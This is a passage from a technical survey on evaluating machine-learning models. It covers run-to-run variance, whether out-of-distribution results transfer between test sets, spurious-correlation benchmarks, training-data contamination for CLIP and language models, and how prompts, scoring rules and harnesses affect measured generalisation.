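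Pairing runs by seed doesn't always help. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares a new method with GRPO on competition problems, also with three seeds. The new method's share of problems solved at the first attempt was 1.0 point higher than GRPO's with the seed used for the main experiment, but 0.1 and 0.5 points lower with the other two. The seed that was best for one method was worst for the other, so pairing gave no benefit. The new method's share solved at least once in 256 attempts was higher with all three seeds, by 2.3 to 4.4 points. Even where pairing works, both methods usually start from the same pretrained model, and the difference between them may change with another model.

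Training once and resampling the test questions to calculate a confidence interval takes less compute than retraining, but the interval only accounts for the choice of questions, not for variation between training runs. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) shows that such an interval can mislead. With one seed, increasing the training set from 2,000 to 2,348 examples reduced the error by 1.0 percentage point, with an interval from 0.1 to 2.0, so the improvement looked significant. With three new seeds, the average errors for the different training set sizes were almost identical. For small test sets, Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend evaluating one finished model ten times. This removes much of the noise from random word choice, but it doesn't account for variation between training runs either.

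Researchers can also rerun only the fine-tuning, which takes far less compute than pretraining. The results then hold only for one pretrained model, and the experiments by Yang and Park suggest that this may leave out the largest source of variation. Rerunning both pretraining and fine-tuning with a small model avoids this problem, but researchers must assume that the spread is similar in a large model. The image classifiers give little support for that assumption, since the larger network had a third of the smaller one's spread on pixelated images and more than twice its spread when the contrast changed.

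## Whether a result on one test set holds on another

With enough reruns, researchers can be confident that a gain is real on the test set they used, but not that it would appear on another test set for the same task. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined whether results carry over between test sets. Their task was deciding whether one sentence implies another, the same task on which the 100 runs of BERT differed so much.

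Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned openly available language models, four from the OPT family with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters and three from the OLMo2 family with 7 to 32 billion. They trained each model on 128, 64 or 32 examples from either MNLI or SNLI, in three separate runs, then tested it on the other of those two datasets and on six more. SciTail comes from science exams, WNLI is about what a pronoun refers to, and RTE is a general inference dataset. Researchers built the other three to expose weaknesses. HANS is the one on which BERT did badly, ANLI contains examples that people wrote to fool earlier models, and PAWS contains pairs of sentences that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. Because annotation policies differ between datasets, Boglioni and colleagues removed every pair labelled "neutral". That leaves two possible answers, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

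The table shows the largest model of each family after training on 128 SNLI examples, with the variation over the three runs.

| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-domain) | 96.1 ± 0.1% | 98.0 ± 0.1% |
| MNLI | 86.0 ± 3.9% | 84.1 ± 5.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8 ± 2.3% | 60.7 ± 5.8% |
| RTE | 70.7 ± 2.5% | 70.9 ± 1.2% |
| HANS | 58.8 ± 5.6% | 66.7 ± 2.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0 ± 1.3% | 65.4 ± 2.6% |
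| WNLI | 52.0 ± 1.4% | 73.9 ± 1.0% |
| PAWS | 49.7 ± 4.1% | 69.6 ± 0.9% |

The two models are almost equally accurate on SNLI itself, but which one generalises better depends on the test set. OPT is 16 points ahead on SciTail but 20 points behind on PAWS, where it does no better than guessing, although the same OPT models reach 86.0% on MNLI. None of the seven models did well on every test set, but no test set was too hard for all of them.

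### Removing the effect of in-domain accuracy

Boglioni and colleagues also examined whether scores on two test sets rise and fall together while a single model trains. The plain correlation between the scores is a poor measure of this. Early checkpoints tend to do badly on everything and later ones better, so the scores can correlate merely because the model is learning the task. They therefore used a *partial correlation*, which measures whether two quantities still vary together after accounting for a third.

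Here is an invented example with five checkpoints:

| In-domain score | Test set 1 | Expected | Residual | Test set 2 | Expected | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 52 | 50 | +2 | 38 | 40 | −2 |
| 75 | 54 | 55 | −1 | 46 | 45 | +1 |
| 80 | 58 | 60 | −2 | 52 | 50 | +2 |
| 85 | 64 | 65 | −1 | 56 | 55 | +1 |
| 90 | 72 | 70 | +2 | 58 | 60 | −2 |

The expected scores come from fitting a straight line that predicts each test score from the in-domain score. The residual is the actual score minus the expected one. In symbols, if $s_t^{d}$ is the score of checkpoint $t$ on test set $d$ and $f^d$ is the fitted line, then

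$$e_t^{d} = s_t^{d} - f^d(s_t^{\text{in-domain}}), \qquad \rho^{1,2} = \operatorname{corr}(e^{1}, e^{2}).$$

The plain correlation between the two test sets is high, at 0.89, but the partial correlation, controlling for in-domain score, is −1. Whenever the model does better on test set 1 than expected from its in-domain score, it does worse than expected on test set 2 by the same amount.

However, a partial correlation does not measure the size of the disagreement. The residuals here are never more than 2 points, while both test scores rise by 20. In-domain accuracy explains 95% of the variance on each test set, and the correlation of −1 describes only the remaining 5%.

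The result can also depend on the shape of $f^d$. Performance on test set 1 improves slowly at first and then quickly, and performance on test set 2 does the reverse. A suitable curve for each test set would fit perfectly and leave no residuals to correlate. Boglioni and colleagues mainly used flexible curves, and report that using straight lines instead had only a minor effect on their results.

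### Correlations that change sign

In experiments by Boglioni and colleagues, the partial correlations between test sets followed no clear pattern. The same two test sets could correlate positively for one model and negatively for another. The correlations were no stronger in larger models, and they differed little between models trained on MNLI and those trained on SNLI. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that agreement between two test sets does not seem to be a fixed property of the pair, and that claims about generalisation need several test sets.

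Some of the changes of sign may be noise. Seven test sets form 21 pairs, so seven models and two training sets give 294 correlations for each number of training examples. With ten independent checkpoints, two unrelated test sets would have a partial correlation beyond ±0.67 about 5% of the time, or in about 15 of the 294 cases. Checkpoints from the same run are not independent, since each continues from the last, so large chance correlations are more common. When a model stays close to 50% on a test set, as OPT does on PAWS, most of the movement in its score is probably noise.

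A changing preference for one answer could also produce negative correlations. For example, "yes" might be correct for 60% of the pairs in one test set and 40% in another. A model that shifts from always answering "no" to always answering "yes" would then go from 40% to 60% accuracy on the first and from 60% to 40% on the second, without learning anything about inference.

The differences between the finished models are better evidence, because they are far too large to be noise of this sort. But the study covers only one task and models of up to about 30 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on very few examples. Boglioni and colleagues could not determine whether the models had seen the test sets during pretraining. Their checks were mostly inconclusive, though they suggest the models had not memorised the test sets outright. If OLMo2 had seen PAWS and OPT had not, contamination could explain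 part of the gap. The study also does not compare training methods, so it does not directly show whether a method that beats ERM on one test set would beat it on another.

### Accuracy on the line

These results seem to contradict *Accuracy on the Line*, which found a very regular relation between in-domain and OOD accuracy. It tested more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. Across 219 models, ImageNet accuracy explained 99.6% of the variance in accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a test set collected by closely following the original ImageNet procedure. For satellite images from later years, the figure was 98.4%. In the experiments that varied them, longer training, more data and different settings changed a model's in-domain and OOD accuracy together, so the relation between the two stayed the same.

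The line is straight only on a *probit* scale, which replaces an accuracy $a$ with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $a$. This stretches differences near 0% and 100%. For example, if OOD accuracy is always 0.5 lower than in-domain accuracy on this scale, an in-domain accuracy of 90% becomes 1.28, and the OOD value is 0.78, which converts back to an accuracy of 78%. An in-domain accuracy of 99% corresponds to an OOD accuracy of 97%. The gap shrinks from 12 points to just over 2, even though both models are on the same line.

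If two OOD test sets both have such a line, models rank in almost the same order on both. A result on one then holds on the other, because both scores mostly reflect in-domain accuracy. But a method designed for robustness is supposed to raise a model's OOD accuracy above what its in-domain accuracy predicts, which places the model above the line. Models can lie close to a line on every test set while their residuals, the small distances above and below it, do not match from one test set to the next. Boglioni and colleagues studied these residuals, and their findings are compatible with a strong overall trend.

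The line also has exceptions within the same study. On tumour images from a new hospital (the Camelyon17 dataset), models with 95% in-domain accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% to 95%. The variation remained large even after each model's results were averaged over ten runs. For animal photos from new cameras, in-domain accuracy explained 88% of the variance in OOD accuracy among models pretrained on ImageNet, but only 54% among models trained from scratch. The two groups also followed different lines, so a line fitted to one would have predicted the other poorly.

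### When the line slopes downwards

Better in-domain accuracy can even go with worse OOD accuracy. Consider models that can classify a photo by its content or by its background. In this invented example, the content gives the right answer 80% of the time everywhere, while the background gives it 95% of the time in the training domain and 20% in the test domain. A model that follows the background for a share $w$ of photos and the content for the rest has an accuracy of

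$$80 + 15w \ \text{ in-domain} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 80 - 60w \ \text{ in the test domain.}$$

As $w$ rises from 0 to 1, in-domain accuracy rises from 80% to 95% and OOD accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, falling four points for each point gained in-domain.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks that the makers of the Camelyon17 dataset had trained with different seeds, and retrained only the last layer of each. They used ten seeds per network and one to ten passes through the training data, which gave 1,000 models. For nearly all the networks, longer retraining went with higher in-domain accuracy and lower OOD accuracy. They then trained another 24,000 classifiers with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. These covered a wider range, in which OOD accuracy first rose and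 then fell as in-domain accuracy increased.

An earlier large study by Wenzel and colleagues reported no such trade-off. Teney and colleagues think its choice of models hid the pattern. When they kept only the models with ten passes from their own data and plotted all ten networks together, the differences between networks hid the trend within each one. The points formed a vertical line, with nearly equal in-domain accuracies and very different OOD accuracies.

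Teney and colleagues also found inverse patterns, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets, where they used standard training methods without the penalty. One was Waterbirds, in which a photo's background usually indicates the type of bird. On Camelyon17, however, the ordinary models' in-domain accuracy varied so little that the trend was sometimes visible only in enlarged plots. The evidence shows that the trade-off can occur in real data, but not how often someone training a model would face a serious one.

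### Whether a benchmark with a line can reveal shortcuts

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that a benchmark is misspecified for testing robustness to spurious features if models with higher accuracy in the training domain also have higher accuracy in the test domain. If models that use every correlation in the training data also do best in the test domain, a method cannot score better by ignoring the unreliable correlations. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that the accuracy pattern disappears when these conditions hold. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), they examined datasets from DomainBed and WILDS. Most of these datasets still showed the pattern.

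If the background in the earlier example were right 85% of the time in the test domain instead of 20%, OOD accuracy would be $80 + 5w$, and the best model in both domains would be the one that uses only the background. The background would still be less reliable than in training, as a benchmark for shortcuts requires, but a method that removed its influence would lose 5 points. The line slopes downwards only if the background is right less often than the content in the test domain, which here means less than 80% of the time.

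Another possible reason the invariance methods did not beat ordinary training (ERM) on most of DomainBed is that shortcuts still help in the test domains, which would give ERM an advantage. This does not show that the invariance methods would win on a better benchmark.

A rising line does not prove that shortcuts are harmless. Suppose the background is again right only 20% of the time in the test domain. Every model follows the background for half of the photos and relies on the content for the rest, which it recognises with an accuracy of 70% to 90%, depending on the model. In-domain accuracy then ranges from 82.5% to 92.5% and OOD accuracy from 45% to 55%, so the models form a rising line. Yet every model would do far better in the test domain if it ignored the background. A line can show that a benchmark cannot reveal shortcuts only if the tested models differ in how much they use them.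 The absence of a line does not prove that a benchmark is suitable either, because accuracies that vary at random do not form a line.

Pooling different kinds of test example can also create a misleading linear trend between in-domain and OOD accuracy. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets and found groups of examples on which higher in-domain accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy. Some groups contained more than half of the test set. For example, a new model might raise accuracy from 60% to 90% on one half of a test set and lower it from 60% to 50% on the other. The pooled score would rise from 60% to 70%, hiding the drop. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers,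 as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data.

A search for examples on which better models score worse will usually find some. Mislabelled images would qualify, for instance, because a better model gives the true answer more often and so disagrees with the label more often. It therefore matters whether the groups are semantically coherent, meaning that their examples have something recognisable in common, and the researchers report that they are.

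Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for events that break a correlation naturally, such as a pandemic. For the model that recognises collapsed lungs by the chest tube, a suitable test set would contain many patients who have not yet been treated.

### Diversity shift and correlation shift

*OoD-Bench* measures how much of each kind of shift a dataset contains. Let $z$ stand for the features of an input that do not determine its label, such as drawing style or colour, and let $p$ and $q$ be the training and test distributions. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the values of $z$ that occur in only one of the two, and $\mathcal{T}$ contains those that occur in both. The amounts of diversity shift and correlation shift are

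$$D_{\text{div}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z) - q(z)|\,dz, \qquad D_{\text{cor}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y|z) - q(y|z)|\,dz.$$

Both lie between 0 and 1. A drawing style that never occurs in training increases the first, and a colour paired with different labels in training and testing increases the second.

For example, the colour in Colored MNIST could be wrong for 10% of the training images and 90% of the test images. Each colour makes up half of the images in both sets, so the square root is 0.5 for each colour. A red image has label 1 with probability 0.9 in training and 0.1 in testing, so the absolute differences for the two labels sum to 1.6, as they do for green. The correlation shift is therefore $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 \times 1.6 + 0.5 \times 1.6) = 0.8$. The diversity shift is 0 because both colours occur in both sets.

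Nobody has a list of the relevant features for real photos, so the researchers train a network to tell training examples from test examples and use its internal features as $z$. On coloured digits like those above, this method gave a correlation shift of 0.67 and a diversity shift of 0.00. It identified the kind of shift correctly but somewhat underestimated the amount.

They put PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17 in the group with mainly diversity shift, and Colored MNIST, NICO and a modified version of CelebA in the group with mainly correlation shift. NICO contains photos of animals and vehicles in various contexts, and CelebA contains photos of celebrities' faces. They then compared ERM with 15 specialised methods. For each dataset, a method gets +1 if its accuracy is above ERM's error bar, −1 if below and 0 if within. The table shows average accuracies, with the total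 of these points in brackets.

| Method | Mainly diversity shift | Mainly correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| RSC | 71.1% (+2) | 61.4% (−1) |
| MMD | 69.7% (+2) | 68.5% (−1) |
| SagNet | 70.4% (+1) | 62.0% (−2) |
| ERM | 70.5% (0) | 63.1% (0) |
| VREx | 70.0% (−1) | 71.7% (+1) |
| Group DRO | 68.9% (−1) | 63.7% (+1) |
| IRM | 70.3% (−1) | 73.0% (0) |

No method has a positive score in both groups. The three that beat ERM under diversity shift do worse than ERM under correlation shift. The reverse is true of Group DRO and of VREx, which penalises differences in risk between the training domains.

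But the scores make this contrast look clearer than it is, because they don't reflect the size of each difference. MMD gets +2 under diversity shift although its average is lower than ERM's. It gets +1 for beating ERM by 0.2 points on PACS, where ERM's error bar happened to be ±0.0, and only −1 for trailing ERM by 4.3 points on Terra Incognita. Under correlation shift, MMD gets −1 despite beating ERM by 21 points on Colored MNIST. VREx and Group DRO get their +1 from Colored MNIST and are within ERM's error bars on the other two datasets. The researchers also chose the settings for Colored MNIST and CelebA using data from the test domain.

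There is fairly good evidence that no method in the comparison reliably beats ERM on both kinds of shift, but only weak evidence that particular methods suit particular shifts. The researchers say it is unclear whether datasets with the same main kind of shift show any compelling pattern.

### Benchmarks that share a name for the problem

Even benchmarks for spurious correlations often rank methods differently. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results for 22 methods by *worst-group accuracy*, a model's accuracy on the group for which it does worst. Results on Waterbirds were negatively correlated with results on NICO++, a dataset of objects in different contexts, and the best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++.

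They explain this by measuring how much a spurious correlation contributes to the difficulty of each benchmark. One model learns by ordinary ERM and another by *reweighting*, which gives more weight to examples from small groups and so makes the shortcut less profitable. Their measure is

$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{correct labels of the worst group} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{correct labels of the worst group} \mid \text{ERM model})}.$$

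A high $K$ means that discouraging the shortcut helps a lot. $K$ is 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.47 for NICO++. The best method reaches a worst-group accuracy of only 37.8% on NICO++, but spurious correlations are apparently not the reason the benchmark is hard. A method that removes shortcuts can therefore succeed on Waterbirds and fail on NICO++ without the two results contradicting each other.

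As a check, Bell and colleagues made Citybirds, a version of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and its $K$ was also 1.32. They also require that ERM fail on some of a benchmark's groups and that different methods get different scores. ImageNetBG fails the first requirement because ERM's accuracy varies between its groups with a standard deviation of only 0.65 points, which leaves no clearly worst group for other methods to improve.

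They recommend choosing a method by its results on the benchmark whose $K$ is closest to that of one's own data. This is more sensible than averaging over benchmarks that test different things, but it requires labels for the groups, and a hospital cannot label scans by a shortcut it does not know about. $K$ also becomes unreliable if the labels are poor.

### Which findings conflict

Several of these disagreements arise because the studies measure different things. On CelebA, *OoD-Bench* reports accuracy over the whole test set of its own modified version, while Bell and colleagues report accuracy on the worst group. The choice of method hardly seems to matter in *OoD-Bench*, where all 16 methods score between 84.5% and 87.5%, but in the study by Bell and colleagues the methods' scores have a standard deviation of 13.9 points. If the worst group makes up 2% of the images, raising its accuracy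 from 40% to 90% raises the overall accuracy by only one point.

Similarly, $D_{\text{cor}}$ and $K$ can differ for the same data, because $D_{\text{cor}}$ describes the data, while $K$ also depends on the model. Colored MNIST has a large correlation shift, but a network given the images in greyscale cannot use the colour, so reweighting by colour would hardly help it.

The amount of training data can also change how two methods compare. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports that IRM beat ERM by 3 points on one version of Colored MNIST with 500 training examples and by 1 point with 2,000. Two studies that use the same test set but different amounts of training data could therefore reach different conclusions about IRM without either being wrong.

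The same training can improve a model's results on one test set and worsen them on another. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models, with 7 and 11 billion parameters, on questions in which a spurious clue in the image suggests a wrong answer. As the share of such questions in the training data grew, both models became more accurate on questions with kinds of spurious clue they had not trained on, but less accurate on ordinary questions. Whether the training helps overall therefore depends on how common each kind of question is in use.

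Researchers disagree more seriously about how to choose a model for a domain nobody has tested. The linear trend in *Accuracy on the Line* suggests choosing the model with the highest in-domain accuracy. Teney and colleagues show that this can miss the best model, and Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue that benchmarks with a linear trend are the least able to reveal this risk. In-domain scores alone do not show whether the model that scores highest would also be the best choice for a new hospital.

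A few labelled examples from the new hospital can show which model is better there, if the models differ as much as the checkpoints on HANS did. Suppose two tumour classifiers both have an in-domain accuracy of 95%, but at the new hospital one is 95% accurate and the other 50%. On 20 independent images from that hospital, the better one would get about 19 right and the other about 10, and the chance of picking the wrong one is below 1%. Domain generalisation researchers would call this oracle selection, but a hospital choosing between the two models has no reason to avoid it.

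## What counts as out-of-distribution for a model trained on the web

The tumour classifiers in the previous section were trained on 30 slides from three hospitals, so it is easy to check that a test slide comes from a fourth. No such check is possible for a model trained on billions of web pages, particularly if its developer keeps the training data secret. A definition that compares $P$ with $Q$ is hard to use when outsiders cannot sample from $P$.

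Even with full access to the data, it would be unclear which distribution $P$ should be. Large models are trained in several stages on different data, and a test includes a prompt and a scoring rule as well as the questions.

### Which stage the test differs from

In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) classified 619 experiments from 449 papers on language processing. Among other things, they recorded the *locus* of each shift, meaning the stages between which the data change. The stages are pretraining on a broad collection of text, further training for a particular purpose (such as fine-tuning), and testing.

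| Where the data change | Example | What the test examines |
|---|---|---|
| Between training and testing, without pretraining | A small network learns to copy numbers near four corners of a cube and has to copy them near the others | The trained model, or the procedure that produced it |
| Between fine-tuning and testing | BERT learns from MNLI and has to answer HANS | Mostly the fine-tuning procedure |
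| Between pretraining and fine-tuning | A model pretrained on web text learns from one hospital's reports and has to handle new reports from the same hospital | Whether pretraining gives a useful starting point |
| Between pretraining and testing | CLIP has to classify sketches without further training | The pretrained model |
| At several points | A model pretrained on web text learns from one hospital's reports and has to handle another's | The whole process |

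The same test can be in-distribution for one stage of training and OOD for another. Suppose a language model is pretrained on data that include radiology reports from hundreds of hospitals, then fine-tuned on reports from one hospital and tested on reports from a second. The test differs from the fine-tuning data, but the pretraining data may have covered it. If the model does well, it may have learned a general skill from fine-tuning, or it may have kept what it learned in pretraining. Testing the model before fine-tuning as well would help distinguish these explanations. Teterwak and colleagues did this with CLIP and found that ordinary fine-tuning made it worse on new domains.

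Current models often go through more stages than these, such as training on sample conversations followed by reinforcement learning. Describing an input as "out-of-distribution" for such a model is therefore incomplete without also naming the training stage.

Many researchers cannot say what data are out-of-distribution for a model trained on the web. Hupkes and colleagues use the term *assumed shift* for experiments in which researchers assume that the test data differ from the training data, without checking or citing evidence. The share of such experiments had risen over the preceding years, and most of them tested a pretrained model directly. They think the main cause is the use of ever larger training collections, which are often private. One of their examples is BIG-bench, a benchmark with several tasks meant to measure generalisation. Its makers used it to test models whose training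 data were not public.

### The prompt and the scoring rule

A language model never receives a bare question $q$. It receives $t(q)$, the question inside some prompt template $t$, and a scoring rule $s$ then compares its output with the correct answer $y$. If $s$ is 0 for an accepted answer and 1 otherwise, the measured risk is

$$R_Q(f; t, s) = \mathbb{E}_{(q,y)\sim Q}\bigl[s\bigl(f(t(q)),\, y\bigr)\bigr].$$

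Changing $t$ changes the distribution of the model's inputs even if the questions stay the same. It can also change the kind of shift. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of a review containing the words "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. If the input contains only these words, moving from software to mascara changes the correct label for the same input, which is a concept shift (Hupkes and colleagues call it label shift). If the prompt also includes the product's name, the inputs differ and each has one correct label, so only a covariate shift remains. If the training data included labelled reviews of both products, there may be no shift.

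Prompts can also contain worked examples. Five labelled reports from the new hospital in the prompt give a model information about the test domain that domain generalisation methods never get. Scores with and without such examples are therefore results on different tasks.

The scoring rule alone can make a model appear to generalise poorly. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 arithmetic questions correctly on both an old and a new test set, but on the new one it writes 15 of the correct answers in words. If the rule accepts only digits, the model's score would fall from 80% to 65%, although its arithmetic is just as good.

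### How much of CLIP's robustness comes from coverage

Networks trained on ImageNet's photos do badly on sketches of the same objects, while CLIP does much better. CLIP might have learned a more general idea of what objects look like, or its training data might contain sketches. Researchers can test these explanations by inspecting LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million captioned web images, and retraining CLIP on selected parts of it.

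Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, looked for close copies of test images. They found near duplicates in LAION-400M for 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of sketches, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's own training set. CLIP was 35% accurate on sketches without similar images in its training data and up to 69% accurate on sketches with duplicates there. But this correlation doesn't show that the duplicates helped, since pictures of common objects may be both easier and more often copied. So they intervened on the training data:

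1. For each test image, find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, using the representations of another CLIP network to measure similarity.
2. Delete every LAION image that is more similar to the test image than that.
3. Train CLIP from scratch on what remains.

Removing close copies of ImageNet-Sketch images from CLIP's training data eliminated 8.3 million of about 201 million images and lowered its accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary photos would score about 14% on the sketches. The close copies therefore explain about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point advantage.

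However, the deletion left many other sketches in the training data. For a test sketch of a dog, for example, it left sketches of cats and any sketch of a dog that was no closer to the test image than an ImageNet photo. The researchers knew this, but did not try to remove the whole sketch domain because they did not see how to define its limits. They asked, for instance, whether a tattoo should count as a sketch.

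A year later, some of the same researchers published *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). It distinguishes *sample contamination*, the presence of test images or their copies in the training data, from *domain contamination*, the presence of other images in the same style. Their rule was to count an image as natural if it preserved fine texture and as a *rendition* if its texture was flat or simplified, as in most sketches and paintings, and to put ambiguous cases in a third category. They labelled thousands of images by hand, trained classifiers on these labels, and kept the 57 million LAION images classified as natural with the most confidence.

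The table shows the accuracy of CLIP networks trained on equal numbers of images. The researchers had also removed images in the wrong style from the test sets.

| Training data (57 million images) | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

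Removing the renditions more than halved accuracy on renditions and did not lower it on natural images. Putting back renditions alone was enough to recover the lost accuracy (second row), so the loss is not explained by the filtering's removal of ambiguous images, which make up at least a quarter of LAION. The relative loss was nearly the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images.

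The researchers conclude that training on web data "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization". This is a bit too strong, because 17.8% is far above chance on test sets with hundreds of classes. Networks trained on more natural images also needed far fewer renditions in training to reach the same accuracy on them. However, accuracy without any renditions in training may be lower than 17.8%, because about 5% of the images classified as natural in a held-out sample were something else. At that rate, nearly 3 million of the 57 million images would not be natural.

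Together, the two studies show that removing copies of the test images from the training data lowers CLIP's performance only slightly, while removing images in the same style lowers it a lot. A contamination check that searches only for copies would therefore miss most of the training data's effect on the test results. The same could happen with language models, since a model may never have seen a particular exam question but have seen thousands like it.

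Training on sketches is a good solution for somebody who only wants to classify sketches. Whether a model generalised to sketches or trained on them matters for predicting how it will do on images that are rare on the web, such as those from a new type of scanner.

### Questions written after the training cut-off

When researchers cannot inspect a model's training data, they can at least test the model on questions written after the data were collected. Hupkes and colleagues cite work by Lazaridou and colleagues that tested language models on text from different periods. The AIME'24 competition problems offer another such test for a model whose training data end in 2023.

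A model cannot have seen copies of test questions published after its training cut-off, provided that the cut-off is accurate and the model cannot search the web. But domain contamination is still possible, because a new competition problem may need the same trick as an old one.

New questions may also be harder than old ones. Suppose a model solves 70% of last year's problems, which it may have seen, and 55% of this year's. To estimate the difference in difficulty, we could test a second model whose training ended before either set appeared. If it scores 50% and 45%, then 5 of the first model's 15 lost points probably reflect harder problems, and the other 10 may reflect contamination. But with 30 problems in each set, the standard error of those 10 points is about 18 if we treat the four results as independent. The comparison would need several hundred problems per set, and once they are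 public, later models may train on them.

### Small models with controlled training text

Researchers can also train a model on text whose contents are known. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) did this because it is hard to define data that are truly OOD for a large language model. The study trained a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories generated by GPT-4 that should contain no typos. It then tested the model on stories in which a chosen share of the words had one typo each. The model read text character by character, because a typo can change how text is split into the larger chunks that most language models use.

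To measure how the network reacted, they trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that describes the first one's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set (here 4,096). Unfamiliar activity should take more features to describe. In the sixth of the network's eight layers, the number of active features rose almost in proportion to the share of words with typos, and was nearly 30% higher when every word had one. As in the experiments by Long and colleagues, the text did not suddenly become OOD at any point.

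This is much better evidence of novelty than is available for any commercial model, but the network studied can do little besides continue children's stories. The count of features also shows only that the network's internal activity changed, not whether the network still continued the stories sensibly.

Suresh and colleagues also added typos to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and gave the questions to larger models. With typos in 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano. GPT-5-thinking-nano's accuracy fell even though most of its reasoning traces suggested that it had detected the typo.

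Suresh and colleagues treat these typos as OOD inputs too, but the web is full of typos, so the argument that worked for TinyStories does not apply. The size of the drops is also puzzling. GPT-4o mini lost 7.3 points when 5% of the words had typos and only another 6.1 points when 75% did. In a 40-word question, that is two words and thirty words, so if typos cause the drop, the first two cause more than half of it. The drops are good evidence that the models are sensitive to small changes in the text, but not that the changed text was outside their training distribution.

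### Estimates of overlap

In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) try to show statistically that a test set is new to models that read both images and text. They count an object in an image as OOD if it has little to do with the main subject or appears in an unusual form. A clock in the background of a photo of a dinner party might qualify. They argue that it makes little sense to look instead for categories that such a model has never encountered, because its training data have no fixed list of categories.

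To find such objects, they used CLIP and a similar network, BLIP-2, to score how well each image matched the name of an object in it. A network flagged a pair of image and name if the pair's score was below a threshold or if another name scored higher. The pairs that both networks flagged form the hard set, and those that only one flagged form the easier set. The benchmark has about 40,000 pairs, with questions such as "Does this image contain a clock?" and their negations. Most of the ten models tested were 20% to 30% less accurate on the hard pairs than on in-distribution ones.

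To argue that these pairs are OOD, Lin and colleagues built a comparison set by the same rules and estimated, for each of 50 open models, what share of the set's pairs matched something in the model's training data. For 49 of the models, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was at most 5%. They inferred that at least 89% of comparable models would also meet this limit. They also showed that the benchmark's pairs have nearly the same distribution as the comparison set. For closed models, whose training data they could not examine, they relied on the drop in accuracy.

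Trying to measure overlap is much better than assuming a shift, but each step has a weakness. The 89% figure is calculated as if the 50 models were independent draws, although open models often share training data. Low overlap between pairs is also weak evidence against domain contamination. Only 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch had near duplicates in LAION, so a count of near duplicates would have classed those sketches as out-of-distribution for CLIP under a 5% threshold, even though half of CLIP's accuracy on renditions depended on having seen renditions. The matching in *OODBench* may be broader than a search for near duplicates, but it still compares pairs rather than domains.

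For closed models the argument is circular, because it uses a model's errors as evidence that the data were OOD. A background clock may be hard to spot because it is small, even if the training data contained many of them. Using CLIP's scores to choose the questions worsens this problem, since many of the tested models may share CLIP's weaknesses.

The results also depend on the prompt. When Lin and colleagues asked the models to analyse the image step by step, accuracy on the hard pairs rose by about 10% for Gemini and two versions of InternVL. Accuracy on in-distribution pairs stayed the same or rose slightly, and accuracy on the easier OOD pairs fell by 2% to 3%. The gap between in-distribution and hard pairs, which was supposed to reveal unfamiliar data, therefore shrank without any change to the images or the training.

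### Newly designed tasks

A test's designers can also invent tasks that should resemble nothing in the training data. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive environments, like small video games, in which the player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, does not publish the environments it uses for verified scores, but outside companies' models receive them during testing.

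A score on such tasks also depends on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a task. The harness tells the model what happens in the environment, carries out the model's actions and controls how much of the history the model can see. For example, a hypothetical model might score 60% with a harness that shows it only the most recent moves and 95% with one that also keeps notes on earlier moves.

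The model's training data are the same in both runs, so the 35-point difference cannot come from how familiar the environments are. Much of the apparent difficulty with new tasks under the first harness must be difficulty in keeping track of a long game. The two difficulties overlap, because a player learns the rules of an unfamiliar game from what happened earlier, and a model that loses this record also loses what it has learned. But the difference still means that neither score measures how new the environments are to the model.

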